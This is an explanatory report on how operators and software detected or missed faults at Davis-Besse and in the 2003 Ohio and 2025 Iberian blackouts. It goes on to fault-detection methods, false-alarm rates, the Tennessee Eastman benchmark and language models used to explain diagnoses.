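| 1:35:30 | The reactor shuts down; a false signal then closes the valves that supply steam to the remaining pump | They expect a routine shutdown, then discover the closed valves, with no alarm to explain them |
| 1:41:08 | Water in the steam generators is low, and emergency feedwater is starting automatically | An operator tries to start it by hand and presses the wrong two buttons, which cuts off both steam generators |
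| 1:41:31 to 1:41:44 | Both emergency pumps run too fast and trip | The operator goes back to the panel and finds the mistake |
| 1:42:00 | Two valves between the pumps and the steam generators fail to reopen | The shift supervisor corrects the button error and the crew tries to open the valves remotely |
| 1:44 | There is still no feedwater | They have run out of options in the control room and send people to the equipment |
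| 1:47:48 to 1:49:28 | The two valves open | Equipment operators have started them by hand |
| 1:51:30 | Water from a small startup pump reaches one steam generator | The assistant shift supervisor has put the pump back into service |
| 1:53:22 to 1:54:46 | Both emergency pumps deliver water | Equipment operators control them at the pumps |

The operator who pressed the wrong buttons knew he wanted to start the emergency feedwater. The buttons were knee-high on a back panel, in two columns of five similar buttons, and none was labelled as starting the emergency feedwater. He needed the fourth pair, for low water level, but pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure. Low pressure normally indicates a broken steam pipe, so the protection system responds by cutting off water to the broken side. Because he pressed both buttons, the system cut off water to both sides, as designed. It had automatically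 begun to start the pumps four seconds earlier, but the low-pressure command took priority.

The supervisor undid the mistake within a minute, and by the NRC's account it would have done little harm if the equipment had then worked. But the mistake may have helped cause the pumps to run too fast. The leading explanation for their excess speed was water that had condensed in long steam pipes, and the low-pressure command brought those pipes into use. Nobody had ever tested the pumps in that arrangement.

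The recovery depended on people who could reach the equipment and knew how to operate it. Two equipment operators ran to a locked pump room three levels below the control room. Neither had done the job before, and they could not open the steam valves properly against the pressure. A more experienced colleague then arrived and used a valve wrench.

The assistant shift supervisor, meanwhile, went to get the startup pump running. Until January that year, operators could start it with one switch in the control room. The company had since isolated it for safety reasons, so he had to open four valves and refit the fuses, at four different places. He took about four minutes, while others had needed 15 to 20 to walk through the procedure. For two hours afterwards, the crew controlled one of the emergency pumps by using hand signals to relay instructions from the control room to the pump.

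The crew could have used the control room to cool the reactor another way, by pumping water into the reactor system and letting it out through the relief valve into the containment building. The emergency procedure required this once both steam generators were "dry", a condition they met at 1:48:51. The shift supervisor held off because he expected the feedwater back at any moment, and because contaminating the building would have shut the plant down for days.

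He also didn't know that the condition had been met. One criterion was a water level below 8 inches, on a gauge that ran from 0 to 250. The other was a pressure below a certain value and falling, and the control room had no chart of that pressure. A computer display installed after Three Mile Island to give operators this sort of information could show both trends, but both of its channels were out of order, and operators had long since stopped relying on it.

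Of the three cases, this one shows most clearly what software could have contributed. Another computer was recording the readings every second, so a program could have reported when the procedure's condition was met. The event log also contained a trace of the false signal that had closed the steam valves, although no alarm lit up on the panel. But no program could have opened the two stuck valves or reset the emergency pumps, because someone had to do both by hand at the equipment.

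The operators also recovered the plant without a full diagnosis. Near the end, the relief valve stuck open again, and its light again showed only the command sent to it. A monitor fitted after Three Mile Island could detect flow through the valve, but it was about seven feet away and the operator did not look at it. He attributed the falling pressure to something else, but closed the block valve as a precaution. This stopped the leak 24 seconds after the relief valve had opened. At Three Mile Island, it had taken more than two hours to close the block valve.

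Weeks after the Davis-Besse event, with the equipment quarantined and engineers taking it apart, the company still had not found the cause of six of the 14 equipment problems it was examining. It later made progress on some of them. *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event* attributes the start of the event to a failed capacitor. During the event, the crew needed to know only which equipment was unavailable and what else could supply water.

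The NRC called the event "beyond the design basis", meaning the plant's designers had not provided for so many failures together. Most of the individual problems were already known. The company had told the NRC in January 1985 that the buttons needed redesigning because a wrong press could block the emergency feedwater. One of the two stuck valves had failed in the same way in March 1984. A fault list could have included each of these problems, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly, and this one involved 12 malfunctions in half an hour. The emergency procedure worked better because it started from the loss of cooling, whatever the cause. A program organised in the same way would not need prior examples of the combination.

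### Faults that operators quietly correct

The NRC team thought that the Davis-Besse operators had performed well as a group, though it listed four notable errors. If the startup pump had also failed, investigators might have blamed the supervisor's decision to hold off the alternative cooling for wrecking the reactor, even though it would have been the same decision, made on the same information. Investigators always know the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who are told an outcome rate it as more likely than people who are not told, and also change their minds about which facts were relevant.

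Investigations can agree on the facts of an accident and still disagree about its causes. Some investigations of Three Mile Island concluded that operator error was the fundamental cause. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the cooling on, but did not think this explained why they had turned it down.

With hindsight, it is easy to write a rule that would have detected the stuck valve, such as an alarm whenever the pressurizer level rises while the pressure falls. But an engineer would have to run the rule on months of ordinary records to learn how often it would give false alarms, and accident reports do not contain those records.

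Selection is probably the bigger problem, because investigators study the faults that became accidents and not the ones crews corrected. In an invented example, crews face 1,000 faults, correct 990 and mishandle 10, each of which becomes an accident. Investigators would find operator error in every accident, although the crews mishandled only 1% of the faults. Someone who read only those accident reports would see a strong case for replacing the crews with software that handled all 10 correctly. If that software mishandled 30 of the other 990 faults, it would triple the number of accidents.

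Some of the missing cases can be recovered. When the company that ran Davis-Besse investigated the plant's relief valve in 1985, it found that such valves had stuck open at six other reactors of the same broad type, for a wide variety of reasons. A stuck relief valve led to a ruined core only at Three Mile Island. This roughly indicates how often crews or circumstances prevented core damage, and circumstances were part of the reason. In the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, but the reactor was at only 9% power. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer who wrote about the event thought the core might well have been uncovered at full power.

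A successful recovery can also hide a fault, much as a level controller can hide a leak. When the valve at Davis-Besse stuck in March 1984, someone opened it by hand. The company's engineers guessed at a cause, changed a setting and tested the valve without the water pressure it would face in an emergency. The valve passed that test but stuck again 15 months later.

The NRC also keeps records of events that stopped short of an accident. Its *Precursor Description and Analysis* for 15 January 1985 describes another loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse, in which one emergency pump became unavailable after its intake switched to a different water source. The same pump's intake switched unnecessarily again during the June event. Even a record like this begins with a reactor shutdown and failed safety equipment. When an operator notices a level drifting and adjusts a valve in time, the only record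 may be a line in the plant's log.

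## What investigations of blackouts show

A plant accident usually stays on one site, but a failure on a power grid can black out several states or countries. Investigators have reconstructed two such blackouts in detail. In Ohio in 2003, operators had about an hour to prevent the blackout, but for most of that time they did not know anything was wrong. In Spain in 2025, operators recognised and corrected one problem, but the correction contributed to another, which brought down the grid in less than 90 seconds.

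### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It started around Cleveland and Akron, in the grid company FirstEnergy's area. By 13:31 three generating units that normally supported the area, including one at Davis-Besse, were out of service. More power therefore had to come in over long lines, but the operators thought it was an ordinary summer afternoon.

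FirstEnergy's control system issued its last valid alarm at 14:14. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the manufacturer, GE Energy, traced the failure to a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of programs that share data. Two programs wrote to the same data at once and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. Customers had run the software for more than three million hours without triggering the bug, and GE needed about eight weeks to find it.

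Unprocessed readings piled up behind the stalled alarm program, and at 14:41 the server running it failed. A backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the first server by 15:08. The alarm program was still stalled, but the staff's checks indicated that every program was running, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

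Most of the control system still worked. It collected valid readings, and operators could open and close breakers, although at times a screen took 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. An operator who paged through the displays could have found a line that had tripped. But operators rely on alarms to know where to look, and this system was not set up to warn them if its alarms failed.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) dates the first clear sign that operators suspected an alarm failure to 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm. NERC, the industry body that set North American grid standards, put the delay at more than 90 minutes. One operator's handwritten log records the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell when the operator wrote the entry.

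The silence itself was a clue. NERC noted that scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in that time. Suppose the usual number was only 40 in 90 minutes, or about nine in 20 minutes. If alarms arrive independently, the chance of none at all in 20 minutes is

e⁻⁸·⁹ ≈ 0.0001

Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this. Still, a simple program could have raised a warning by about 14:35. Sending a test alarm every minute and confirming that it appears would be more reliable.

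### Three lines and a blind coordinator

FirstEnergy lost its first major line, Harding-Chamberlin, at 15:05, when it touched a tree while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines, and two more hit trees at 15:32 and 15:41. All three were within their emergency limits. NERC considered it extremely unlikely that three lines would trip at random within about half an hour, and blamed trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The N-1 rule protects a grid against any single loss, but a shared cause, such as overgrown trees, can produce several losses.

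A second control room, at the Midwest ISO (MISO), should have noticed the danger. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, a regional organisation that monitors the grids of several companies. It normally ran a state estimator every five minutes and used the results for contingency analysis.

At about 12:15 the estimator produced a bad result because its model still showed a line in service that was out. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger while he looked for the error. He corrected the model but forgot to switch the trigger back on, and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again because the model still showed another company's line in service after it had tripped. An engineer suspected this line, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. They cleared up the mistake by telephone after 15:29. Contingency analysis worked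 again at 15:41, as the third line was tripping.

MISO received signals from the breakers on FirstEnergy's lines, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals. MISO did not learn of the 15:05 trip until that evening.

### Calls that contradicted the screens

People outside the control room kept phoning with evidence of a problem. At 14:32 the neighbouring grid company American Electric Power (AEP) reported that a line it shared with FirstEnergy had briefly tripped five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had no record of it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own relay, and a FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. AEP then dismissed its own correct evidence as a "fluke".

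From 15:35 the calls became more frequent. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect trouble on somebody else's grid. At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers," but he may not have told his colleagues.

Some of the evidence was misleading. A tree-trimming crew had seen a line touch a tree but named the wrong line, and the operator's screen showed power flowing on the line they named. At 15:56 PJM, the neighbouring area's coordinator, called to say FirstEnergy's Sammis-Star line was above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy couldn't confirm this. Its limit for the line was 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while PJM's was 1,076, so a load between the two would have been an emergency only by PJM's limit.

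The operators could have realized much earlier that their alarm system had failed. By 14:32 they had received no alarms for 18 minutes, three remote terminals had stopped working, a colleague had complained that some figures wouldn't update, and AEP had reported a trip that was missing from their records. An alarm failure would explain all four clues, but they had reached different people, some of whom worked across the hall from each other and kept separate handwritten logs.

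### What could still have been done

After the 15:05 trip, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct that. Its contingency analysis software could have revealed the violation, but nobody consulted it that afternoon. Operators ran the software only by hand because the automatic version had caused problems since 1995.

By the time the danger was apparent, the remedy was to cut off customers. The task force estimated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about 12% of FirstEnergy's load, could have averted the blackout, which interrupted 61,800 megawatts. Disconnecting 500 to 1,000 megawatts before the third line tripped would probably have been enough. The task force was less sure about timing. In one passage, it treated the loss of the Sammis-Star line at 16:05:57 as the deadline, and in another it doubted that even a large cut would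 have worked after 15:46.

The decision to cut off customers was harder than it looks in hindsight. No major line exceeded its normal rating until 15:32, and few operators would black out part of a city based on a forecast. FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for emergencies and could disconnect few customers remotely. When neighbouring operators recognised the overload, AEP asked PJM to cancel 350 megawatts of power trades, but later analysis found that this would have made little difference because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

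The Sammis-Star line tripped without touching a tree, because its relay measured high current and low voltage and reacted as if there were a short circuit. Within about six minutes, lines and power stations had disconnected across the northeast. NERC judged that the equipment in place could hardly have stopped the cascade.

### Voltage, reactive power and oscillations

The Iberian blackout was a failure of voltage control, which depends on reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars. It does no useful work, but a surplus raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it.

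A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces depends on its voltage and stays nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current:

surplus = amount produced − amount absorbed at full load × (share of full load)²

Suppose a hypothetical line produces 60 megavars of reactive power and absorbs the same amount when it carries 600 megawatts. At half that flow, it still produces 60 megavars but absorbs only 15, leaving a surplus of 45. Lightly loaded lines therefore push voltage up. Operators can absorb the surplus with shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid. Generators can absorb it too, and many can adjust the amount automatically as the voltage changes.

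Oscillations are a separate problem. Generators across continental Europe turn in step, but after a disturbance, groups of them can speed up and slow down against each other, sending power back and forth between regions. If nothing damps the swings, they can grow until lines trip. Grid companies damp them by strengthening the connections between regions or reducing the power they carry.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

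*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid companies, attributes the blackout to a combination of weaknesses in how Spain controlled voltage rather than to a single root cause. The panel consisted of 49 experts from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators.

Two oscillations preceded the blackout. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, power electronics at generating plants in southern Spain caused the first, which began at 12:03 and repeated about every 1.6 seconds. The second began at 12:19 and followed a familiar pattern in which large parts of Europe's grid swing against each other about every five seconds.

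Operators in Spain and France noticed both oscillations and followed an agreed procedure. They reduced Spain's exports, reconnected lines within Spain and set the direct-current link to France to carry a constant flow. The second oscillation was over by 12:22.

The same actions raised the voltage. Cutting exports reduced the current on the lines, so the lines absorbed less reactive power. Reconnecting lines had a similar effect. If a second identical line is added to the one in the invented example, each carries 300 megawatts. Together they produce 120 megavars and absorb 30, leaving a surplus of 90, twice the surplus from halving the flow on a single line. ENTSO-E considers the voltage rise a natural result of the procedure and notes that voltages stayed within Spain's limits.

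The oscillations had also made the voltage dip, so operators had disconnected some reactors to raise it. They now needed those reactors back. Spanish operators switched reactors by hand, deciding on each one and then sending the command. They had reconnected some, but at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and they had no time to connect the rest.

### The last 90 seconds

From 12:32:00 voltage rose at many points at once. Large solar and wind plants were reducing their output by about 500 megawatts, and most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that made 100 megawatts and absorbed 20 megavars, for example, would absorb only 10 after halving its output. The drop in output raised the voltage, and the plants did not act to lower it. Some rooftop solar systems also switched themselves off because of the high voltage.

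| Time | What happened | Seconds after first large trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW | 19 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces lose another 928 MW | 20 to 21 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 24 |
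| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, fails | 27 |

Every plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left almost no margin because generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440. Some disconnected at voltages they were supposed to withstand.

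An operator who understood the first trip immediately would have had 19 seconds before the second. Automatic load shedding started, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency. Disconnecting customers reduces the current on the lines, and EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) warns that this can make high voltage worse. The blackout was largely a systemic failure of automation, since the load shedding worked as designed and many of the plants were operating in the mode the rules prescribed.

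### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid company, blames generators. In its first account, Red Eléctrica (2025) wrote that conventional power stations had not absorbed the reactive power that the rules required, and that other plants had disconnected when they should have stayed on. It argued that its reactors had worked correctly but could not replace generators that adjust continuously. When the panel reported, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail" ("no falló"). It counted at least nine incorrect disconnections, far more than the N-1 rule covers, and said that the voltage on its own grid was within limits at the time.

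The panel's findings support much of this. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power target less than 75% of the time, and many plants had protection settings that differed from the requirements. Red Eléctrica also cites simulations by panel members from other organisations, in which the blackout did not happen when conventional generators absorbed more reactive power.

But those simulations don't single out the generators as the cause. Power Magazine reports that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, so the unused reactors might also have helped if operators had connected them in time. The panel lists manual reactor switching among the causes. It also declined to assign liability, so the lack of a finding against Red Eléctrica does not clear the company. Comparing nine disconnections with the N-1 rule is also somewhat misleading because the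 disconnections, like the tree contacts in Ohio, were not independent. High voltage helped to trigger one after another.

Others put more of the blame on the grid company, Red Eléctrica. The Spanish government's investigation in June 2025 found planning failures as well as premature disconnections (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). EPRI, an American research institute, noted that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies that own plants, paid for EPRI's review. Red Eléctrica replies that the panel did not list its scheduling among the causes.

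Some of the dispute may never be settled. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not determine why some generators tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings.

ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe but, as at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, someone had already seen most of the individual problems. EPRI describes repeated high voltages and disconnections in Spain before that day, and the panel found causes similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe.

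### Diagnosis, fast control and rules

Better diagnosis would have helped most in Ohio. The operators needed to connect a handful of odd reports with the fact that their alarm system had gone silent, and they had 33 minutes between AEP's first call and the loss of the first major line. Ordinary software could have done much of this by testing the alarms and running contingency analysis every few minutes. A more capable AI system might also have compared the telephone calls with the readings and suggested that the alarms had failed. It would have needed access to both, and a model of the grid more up to date than MISO's.

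In Spain, diagnosis could have helped only before 12:32. Operators knew about the oscillations, but they also needed to foresee how their remedies, together with falling solar output, would affect the voltage a few minutes later. Software can simulate an action before an operator takes it. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, or roughly one every two or three minutes if spread over four or five hours. Grid analysis tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so operators could have changed the grid again before seeing the effect of their last action. No public report documents which tools Red Eléctrica's operators had or how well those tools worked, so it is hard to say how much difference better software would have made.

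EPRI also doubts that the damping measures dealt with the underlying cause, since oscillations kept returning that morning. It asks why operators did not start hydroelectric plants, which other grids use for damping. Starting one could have damped the oscillations without reducing the load on the lines, and a plant that also controlled voltage would have helped with the voltage problem too. Programs that advise operators on grid actions, including the AI agents researchers are now testing, would have to compare remedies in this way.

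The final cascade required fast automatic control. A controller can measure the voltage at a substation and connect a reactor when it stays too high, with a short delay so that it doesn't respond to every swing. The panel recommends automating the reactors. In Ohio, a similar scheme could have disconnected customers automatically when the voltage fell too low, as some other North American grids already did. Engineers can specify these responses in advance, without AI. Operators were still switching reactors by hand in 2025, which supports the view that some tasks stay with people because of cost or habit.

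Fast control also depends on what generators are required to do. The panel wants renewable plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and grid companies to check that protection settings don't disconnect plants too early. It also found that the rules for conventional generators didn't specify how quickly they had to respond, and that they faced no penalty for falling short. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), Spain's renewable plants could already control voltage. Red Eléctrica had asked for a rule requiring them to do so and was still waiting for the regulator to approve it when the grid collapsed.

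## How software detects and diagnoses faults, and how it is tested

In many of these accidents and blackouts, the control room had readings that could have revealed the fault, but nobody put them together in time. Engineers have been writing software to combine such readings for decades. They test most of it on one simulated chemical plant, where it scores well. It does worse on new types of fault, on plants that change what they make, and on data from real equipment.

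### Predict, subtract, test

A fault detector predicts what a reading should be if everything is normal and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. It then tests whether the difference, called the residual, is too large to be noise.

For the leaking tank, the predicted difference between inflow and outflow is zero, and the residual is 10 cubic metres an hour. Whether that is large depends on how noisy the meters are. If the difference normally has a standard deviation of 2, noise would almost never produce a residual that large, but if the standard deviation is 8, it would do so about a fifth of the time.

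The prediction can come from equations for the conservation of mass and energy, or from software trained on records of normal operation. Some trained detectors forecast the next reading from earlier ones. Others, called autoencoders, compress all the readings into a few numbers and then rebuild the readings from them. An autoencoder is trained only on normal data, so it rebuilds abnormal data badly, and the rebuilding error is the residual. A simpler method fits a linear formula for each sensor that predicts its reading from the readings of all the other sensors.

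Learned detectors depend on training data recorded during normal operation. If a relief valve was already leaking when engineers collected the data, as one was at Three Mile Island before the accident, the software learns that a hot discharge pipe is normal.

### Two statistics for many sensors

Most readings in a plant rise and fall together, and a fault often shows up as a break in that pattern. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to look for such breaks. The software first standardises each reading by subtracting its normal average and dividing by its normal standard deviation. It then finds the directions in which the readings usually vary together and keeps the few that account for most of the variation. From these it calculates two numbers for every new set of readings:

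T² = sum over the kept directions of (distance moved along the direction)² ÷ (normal variance along it)

SPE = sum of the squares of whatever the kept directions cannot account for

T² is large when the plant has moved unusually far in a familiar direction, while SPE, the squared prediction error, is large when the readings break the relationships the model has learned. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) treats SPE, which it calls Q, as the indicator of novel events because they break those relationships.

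Suppose the readings from two thermometers in the same vessel have a correlation of 0.9. After the software standardises the readings, the direction in which both rise together has a variance of 1.9, and the direction in which one rises while the other falls has a variance of 0.1. The software keeps the first direction.

Now the thermometers read +2 and −2. Both readings are within a limit of three standard deviations, so no ordinary alarm sounds. They average zero, so the model predicts zero for both. The residuals are therefore 2 and −2, and SPE is 4 + 4 = 8, compared with a normal value of about 0.1. The table compares this with two cases in which the thermometers agree, using limits that normal data would exceed 1% of the time.

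| Thermometer readings | T² (limit 6.6) | SPE (limit 0.66) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and +2 | 4.2 | 0 | Warm, but within the normal range |
| +2.8 and +2.8 | 8.3 | 0 | Unusually hot, and the thermometers agree |
| +2 and −2 | 0 | 8 | The thermometers contradict each other |

In the last case, the software detects a fault but cannot diagnose it, because each thermometer contributes 4 to the total of 8 and the statistic therefore cannot be used to identify which one is wrong.

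### False alarms

Vyas and Mercangöz use both statistics in their simulated acetone plant and set each limit at the 99th percentile or slightly higher. At the 99th percentile, about one normal sample in a hundred exceeds the limit, which is far too many for a detector that runs all day.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% causes trouble. A detector that runs one test a minute runs 525,600 tests a year, so it gives about

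525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526 false alarms a year

If the plant has ten real faults in that year and the detector finds 95% of them, the share of alarms that are real is

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 526) ≈ 1.8%

An operator who investigated every alarm would find nothing wrong about 98% of the time. A hundred such detectors on one operator's section would produce six false alarms an hour, which is the limit of what the automation society ISA considers very likely acceptable.

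Engineers can raise the limit, but the detector then misses smaller faults. They can also add a persistence test, which ignores a high statistic until it has lasted for several samples. Vyas and Mercangöz require three consecutive high samples. Real disturbances last longer than a minute, so one false exceedance makes the next more likely. If false exceedances were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 1,900 years at one test a minute. The table assumes that a false exceedance has a 50% chance of continuing into the next minute, and that the detector still finds 9.5 of the ten real faults.

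| Rule | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Least added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at every exceedance | 526 | 1.8% | None |
| Group consecutive exceedances into one alarm | 263 | 3.5% | None |
| Group them, and wait for three in a row | 66 | 13% | 2 minutes |

Most alarms are still false under the strictest rule, but there are only about 75 a year, or one every five days, so an operator can look into each one.

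The delay is two minutes only if the fault is obvious. A faint fault might push the statistic over the limit in half of all minutes, at random. A detector that reacts to one exceedance would then take two minutes on average to detect it, and one that waits for three in a row would take 14. The delay also grows with the time between samples. At one sample every three minutes, a common rate in test data, the delay is six minutes even for an obvious fault.

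Software can also group alarms from different sensors that probably share a cause. This reduces the number of messages an operator has to read, but not the number of mistakes. If the software waits five minutes to see which alarms belong together, the first message arrives five minutes late, and alarms from a second fault during that time may be grouped with those from the first.

### Fault signatures

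Software can diagnose a fault by running several checks and comparing which ones fail with each known fault's signature, the pattern of failed checks that the fault would produce. In an invented example, liquid flows along a pipe past three flowmeters, A, B and C, and the software checks whether each pair agrees.

| Fault | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter A reads high | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
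| Leak between A and B | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Meter B reads low | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Leak between B and C | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Meter C reads low | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

Suppose flow meters A, B and C are installed in that order along a pipe. If A and C agree but B differs from both, meter B is wrong. If B and C agree but A differs from both, the cause could be a faulty meter A or a leak between A and B. A meter A that reads 10% high and a leak of the matching size give the same three readings. No algorithm can distinguish the two faults from those readings, however much data it was trained on, because it would have to give different answers to the same input.

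A fourth meter upstream of A would distinguish the two faults, because its reading would differ from A's only if A were faulty. Operators could also shut off the pipe and watch for a loss, as with the tank. Without a new sensor or a test, the software can only report which fault is more common. Engineers call a fault isolable if the available checks distinguish it from every other fault on the list. They can work this out on paper and find the ambiguous pairs before they write any software.

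Two faults at once can also produce a pattern that isn't in the table. If there is a leak between A and B while meter C reads low, all three checks fail. Software that has to choose the closest match will give a wrong or incomplete answer.

### Physical models and PRO-AID

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States applies this approach to nuclear equipment in its PRO-AID program, described in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024). Engineers write equations for the mass, momentum and energy in each component and fit a few constants to data from normal operation. Each equation links several sensors, and its two sides should agree. If they don't, either one of those sensors or part of the equipment is faulty. Where a sensor is missing, the program calculates what it would have shown and uses the result as a virtual sensor.

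PRO-AID then works backwards from the failed checks to the faults that could explain them. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, the tool gives a probability for each fault.

The Argonne team tested the program on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. Operators added 10°C to the output of one thermocouple on a heat exchanger. Five checks failed about a minute later, which was the time the program needed to rule out noise. A sixth check still passed, apparently because it used a virtual sensor in place of that thermocouple. Of the nine faults on the list, only a failure of that thermocouple fitted this pattern.

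PRO-AID made the diagnosis, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, explained it. An intermediate program gave GPT-4 a list of the sensors, faults and checks, and the links between them, and restricted its answers to that material to prevent made-up facts. When a user asked why the other faults had been ruled out, GPT-4 answered that each would have triggered a different set of checks, which an operator could verify from the list.

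GPT-4's comments on raw data were less convincing. When asked about a healthy thermocouple, it wrote that the readings were becoming less consistent but concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The demonstration covered only one fault, which the team had introduced itself, so it provides no error rate. Argonne declined to comment on its plans for the program, according to *Nuclear Power for AI; AI for Nuclear Power?* in Communications of the ACM.

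A physical model doesn't need recordings of past faults. It can also detect a fault that nobody listed, because the energy balance fails whatever the cause, although it can't name that fault. But somebody has to write the equations for each plant and update them when the equipment changes.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns the signature of each fault from many recordings that engineers have labelled with the fault that was present. It can use the size, speed and order of the changes, which a table of passed and failed checks leaves out, so it can sometimes distinguish faults that cause the same checks to fail. If two faults produce the same recordings, a classifier cannot tell them apart, and neither can any other method that uses those recordings.

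Labelled recordings of faults are scarce, partly because faults are rare. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* that companies also often document their faults incompletely and generally can't cause one on purpose. They write that, until recently, the only openly available data on faults in a chemical process came from a simulation.

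### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

That simulation is the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and based on a real plant. Gases react to form two liquid products, and the plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper that removes leftover reactants from the product. The software receives 52 variables, of which 41 are measurements and 11 are valve positions or flow settings. It receives them every three minutes in the version most researchers now use. The chemical analysers are slower, and their readings show the composition as it was 6 to 15 minutes earlier.

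This version has 20 faults. Seven are sudden changes, such as the loss of a feed. Five are random variations, one is a slow drift in the reaction, and two are sticking valves. The designers did not disclose the last five. Each test run lasts 48 hours, and the fault starts after eight hours.

Researchers widely regard three of the 20 faults as undetectable and often leave them out, which raises the average score. Faults 3 and 9 change the temperature of one feed, and fault 15 makes a cooling-water valve stick. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) included all three in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, which tested a neural network that learned only from normal data. The score is the chance that the detector rates a faulty stretch of data as more abnormal than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector averaged 0.772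 across all 20 faults and 0.816 without those three, which scored between 0.50 and 0.54.

The same network scored only 0.515 on fault 4, a sudden rise in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water that other methods detect easily. It did poorly on most of the sudden changes and much better on random variations and drift. This is probably because the researchers subtracted the average from each stretch of data before feeding it to the network. After a sudden change, the readings are steady at a new level, so subtracting the average removes the evidence that they changed.

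The group's separate comparison of simpler methods shows that accuracy depends heavily on the method. In *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 17 faults, leaving out the three hard ones. A set of linear formulas, one per sensor, was the best overall. It was 99.7% accurate on faults 4 and 5, but only 65% to 70% accurate on five others. A form of PCA was only 16% accurate on fault 5, a change in the condenser's cooling water. This is probably because controllers return most readings to normal after the fault but leave a valve in a new position, which is easier to detect with a formula dedicated to that valve than with a plant-wide total.

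Diagnosis scores on known faults are higher still. In that comparison, the best classifier, a neural network that reads each stretch of data forwards and backwards, named the right fault 98.76% of the time, while two methods based on decision trees did so 91% and 93% of the time. All three had trained on examples of the same 20 faults in the same simulated plant.

The researchers also tried to show operators why a detector had raised an alarm, by ranking the variables that contributed most to the residual. For fault 4, the largest contribution came from the flow of cooling water to the reactor. This is a useful clue, but the change in flow is the controller's response to the fault, which is that the cooling water coming in is warmer. The plant has no sensor for the temperature of that incoming water.

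Their graph network raised similar doubts about learned explanations. It assigns a weight to each pair of sensors, and other researchers have treated such weights as a map of the plant's connections. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared the weights with 22 known physical links. None of the ten strongest weights matched a known link, whereas four of the ten strongest ordinary correlations did. Software can therefore detect a fault well without learning how the fault spreads.

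### Language models above a classifier

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested whether language models, which have general knowledge of chemical plants, could improve on a classifier's answer by weighing it against the data. The test used seven recent models and 150 Tennessee Eastman runs, each either normal or with one of five faults. The language models were right 64.67% of the time on their own and 77.43% with advice from a small statistical classifier, but the classifier alone was right 83.33% of the time.

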